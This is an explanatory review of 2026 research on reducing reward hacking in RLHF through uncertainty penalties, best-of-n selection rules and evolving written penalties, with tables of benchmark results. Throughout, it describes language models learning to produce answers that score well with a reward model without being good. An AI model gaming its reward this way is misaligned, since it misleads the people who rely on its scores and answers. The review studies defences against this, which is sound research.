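A language model trained for long enough against a reward model tends to produce answers that score well without being good. If those answers lie where the reward model has little data, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the score should help.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common penalties are cases of one formula. Given a distribution over an answer's reward r, the penalised reward is

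−τ log E[exp(−r/τ)].

A large τ gives nearly the mean reward, and a small τ gives nearly the lowest possible reward. If eight of ten reward models score an answer 8 and the other two score it 2, the result is close to 6.8 for a large τ and close to 2 for a small one. If the distribution is Gaussian, the formula reduces to the mean minus σ²/(2τ), where σ² is the variance.

| τ | Exact formula | Gaussian version |
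|---|---|---|
| Very large | 6.80 | 6.80 |
| 5 | 6.09 | 6.16 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 0.40 |

At τ = 0.5, the Gaussian version is lower than any of the ten scores, which is hard to justify. The variance is also uncertain when there are few reward models, with a typical error of about 71% for five models. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a Gaussian posterior over the last layer's weights could replace the ensemble with little extra computation. They give no experiments and stress that a penalty helps only if the estimated uncertainty tracks the reward model's real errors.

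*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports the clearest experiment with a language model. The method trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network reproduces them poorly on unusual answers, so its error serves as the uncertainty penalty. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and each rule selected one. The table gives the percentage of correct selections at the best number of answers, followed by the percentage with all 512.

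| Selection rule | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty clearly reduced the damage from having more answers to choose from. But on the two benchmarks that the small network had not trained on, ignoring the reward model worked best. Much of the benefit there came from choosing typical answers instead of relying on a poor reward model. Yu and colleagues prove that the method beats plain selection, but only in a simplified linear setting. The experiments involved a small model choosing among finished answers with checkable solutions, which is a very different task from training a large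 model on open-ended requests.

Liu and colleagues found smaller gains when they used the lower end of their confidence interval to choose among 20 to 128 answers. A stronger reward model, used in place of human judges, scored the chosen answers 0.7% to 2.2% higher than those chosen by the plain estimate. The pessimistic rule did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, some of which added other penalties.

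Two other methods from 2026 build uncertainty into training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reduces the influence of unreliable scores when the language model learns from groups of answers, and reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward from a few hidden, non-negative factors and infers a distribution over them. It reports less over-optimisation and rewards that are easier to interpret.

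*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses a much smaller task, in which an agent moves around a grid of 100 cells, three of them traps that offer a tempting but misleading reward. Dividing each action's estimated value by a measure of uncertainty cut visits to the traps by 93.6%.

However, part of that uncertainty came from three simulated annotators, one of whom was programmed to be noisiest at the traps, so the uncertainty signal marked the places the agent had to avoid. In a smaller grid, the method still cut trap visits from about 16 to 4 without the annotators, so they do not explain the whole improvement. The reported results are also inconsistent. The agent's observed return was 9.1 and its true return was −4.0, a gap of 13.1, yet Singha reports a gap of 3.2. Further tests on simulated walking robots also involved no language models or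 human raters, so the 93.6% is weak evidence about either.

Penalties for uncertainty also can't correct errors that a reward model makes confidently. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. While the language model trains, a second model periodically reads its answers and writes penalties for these habits. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer.

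In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising its score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. Adding the written penalties allowed longer training and produced better final results. The benefit remained even after the researchers retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had found. Each written penalty acts as a new feature with a negative weight, added when a person or, in this case, another language model identifies something the existing features have missed.
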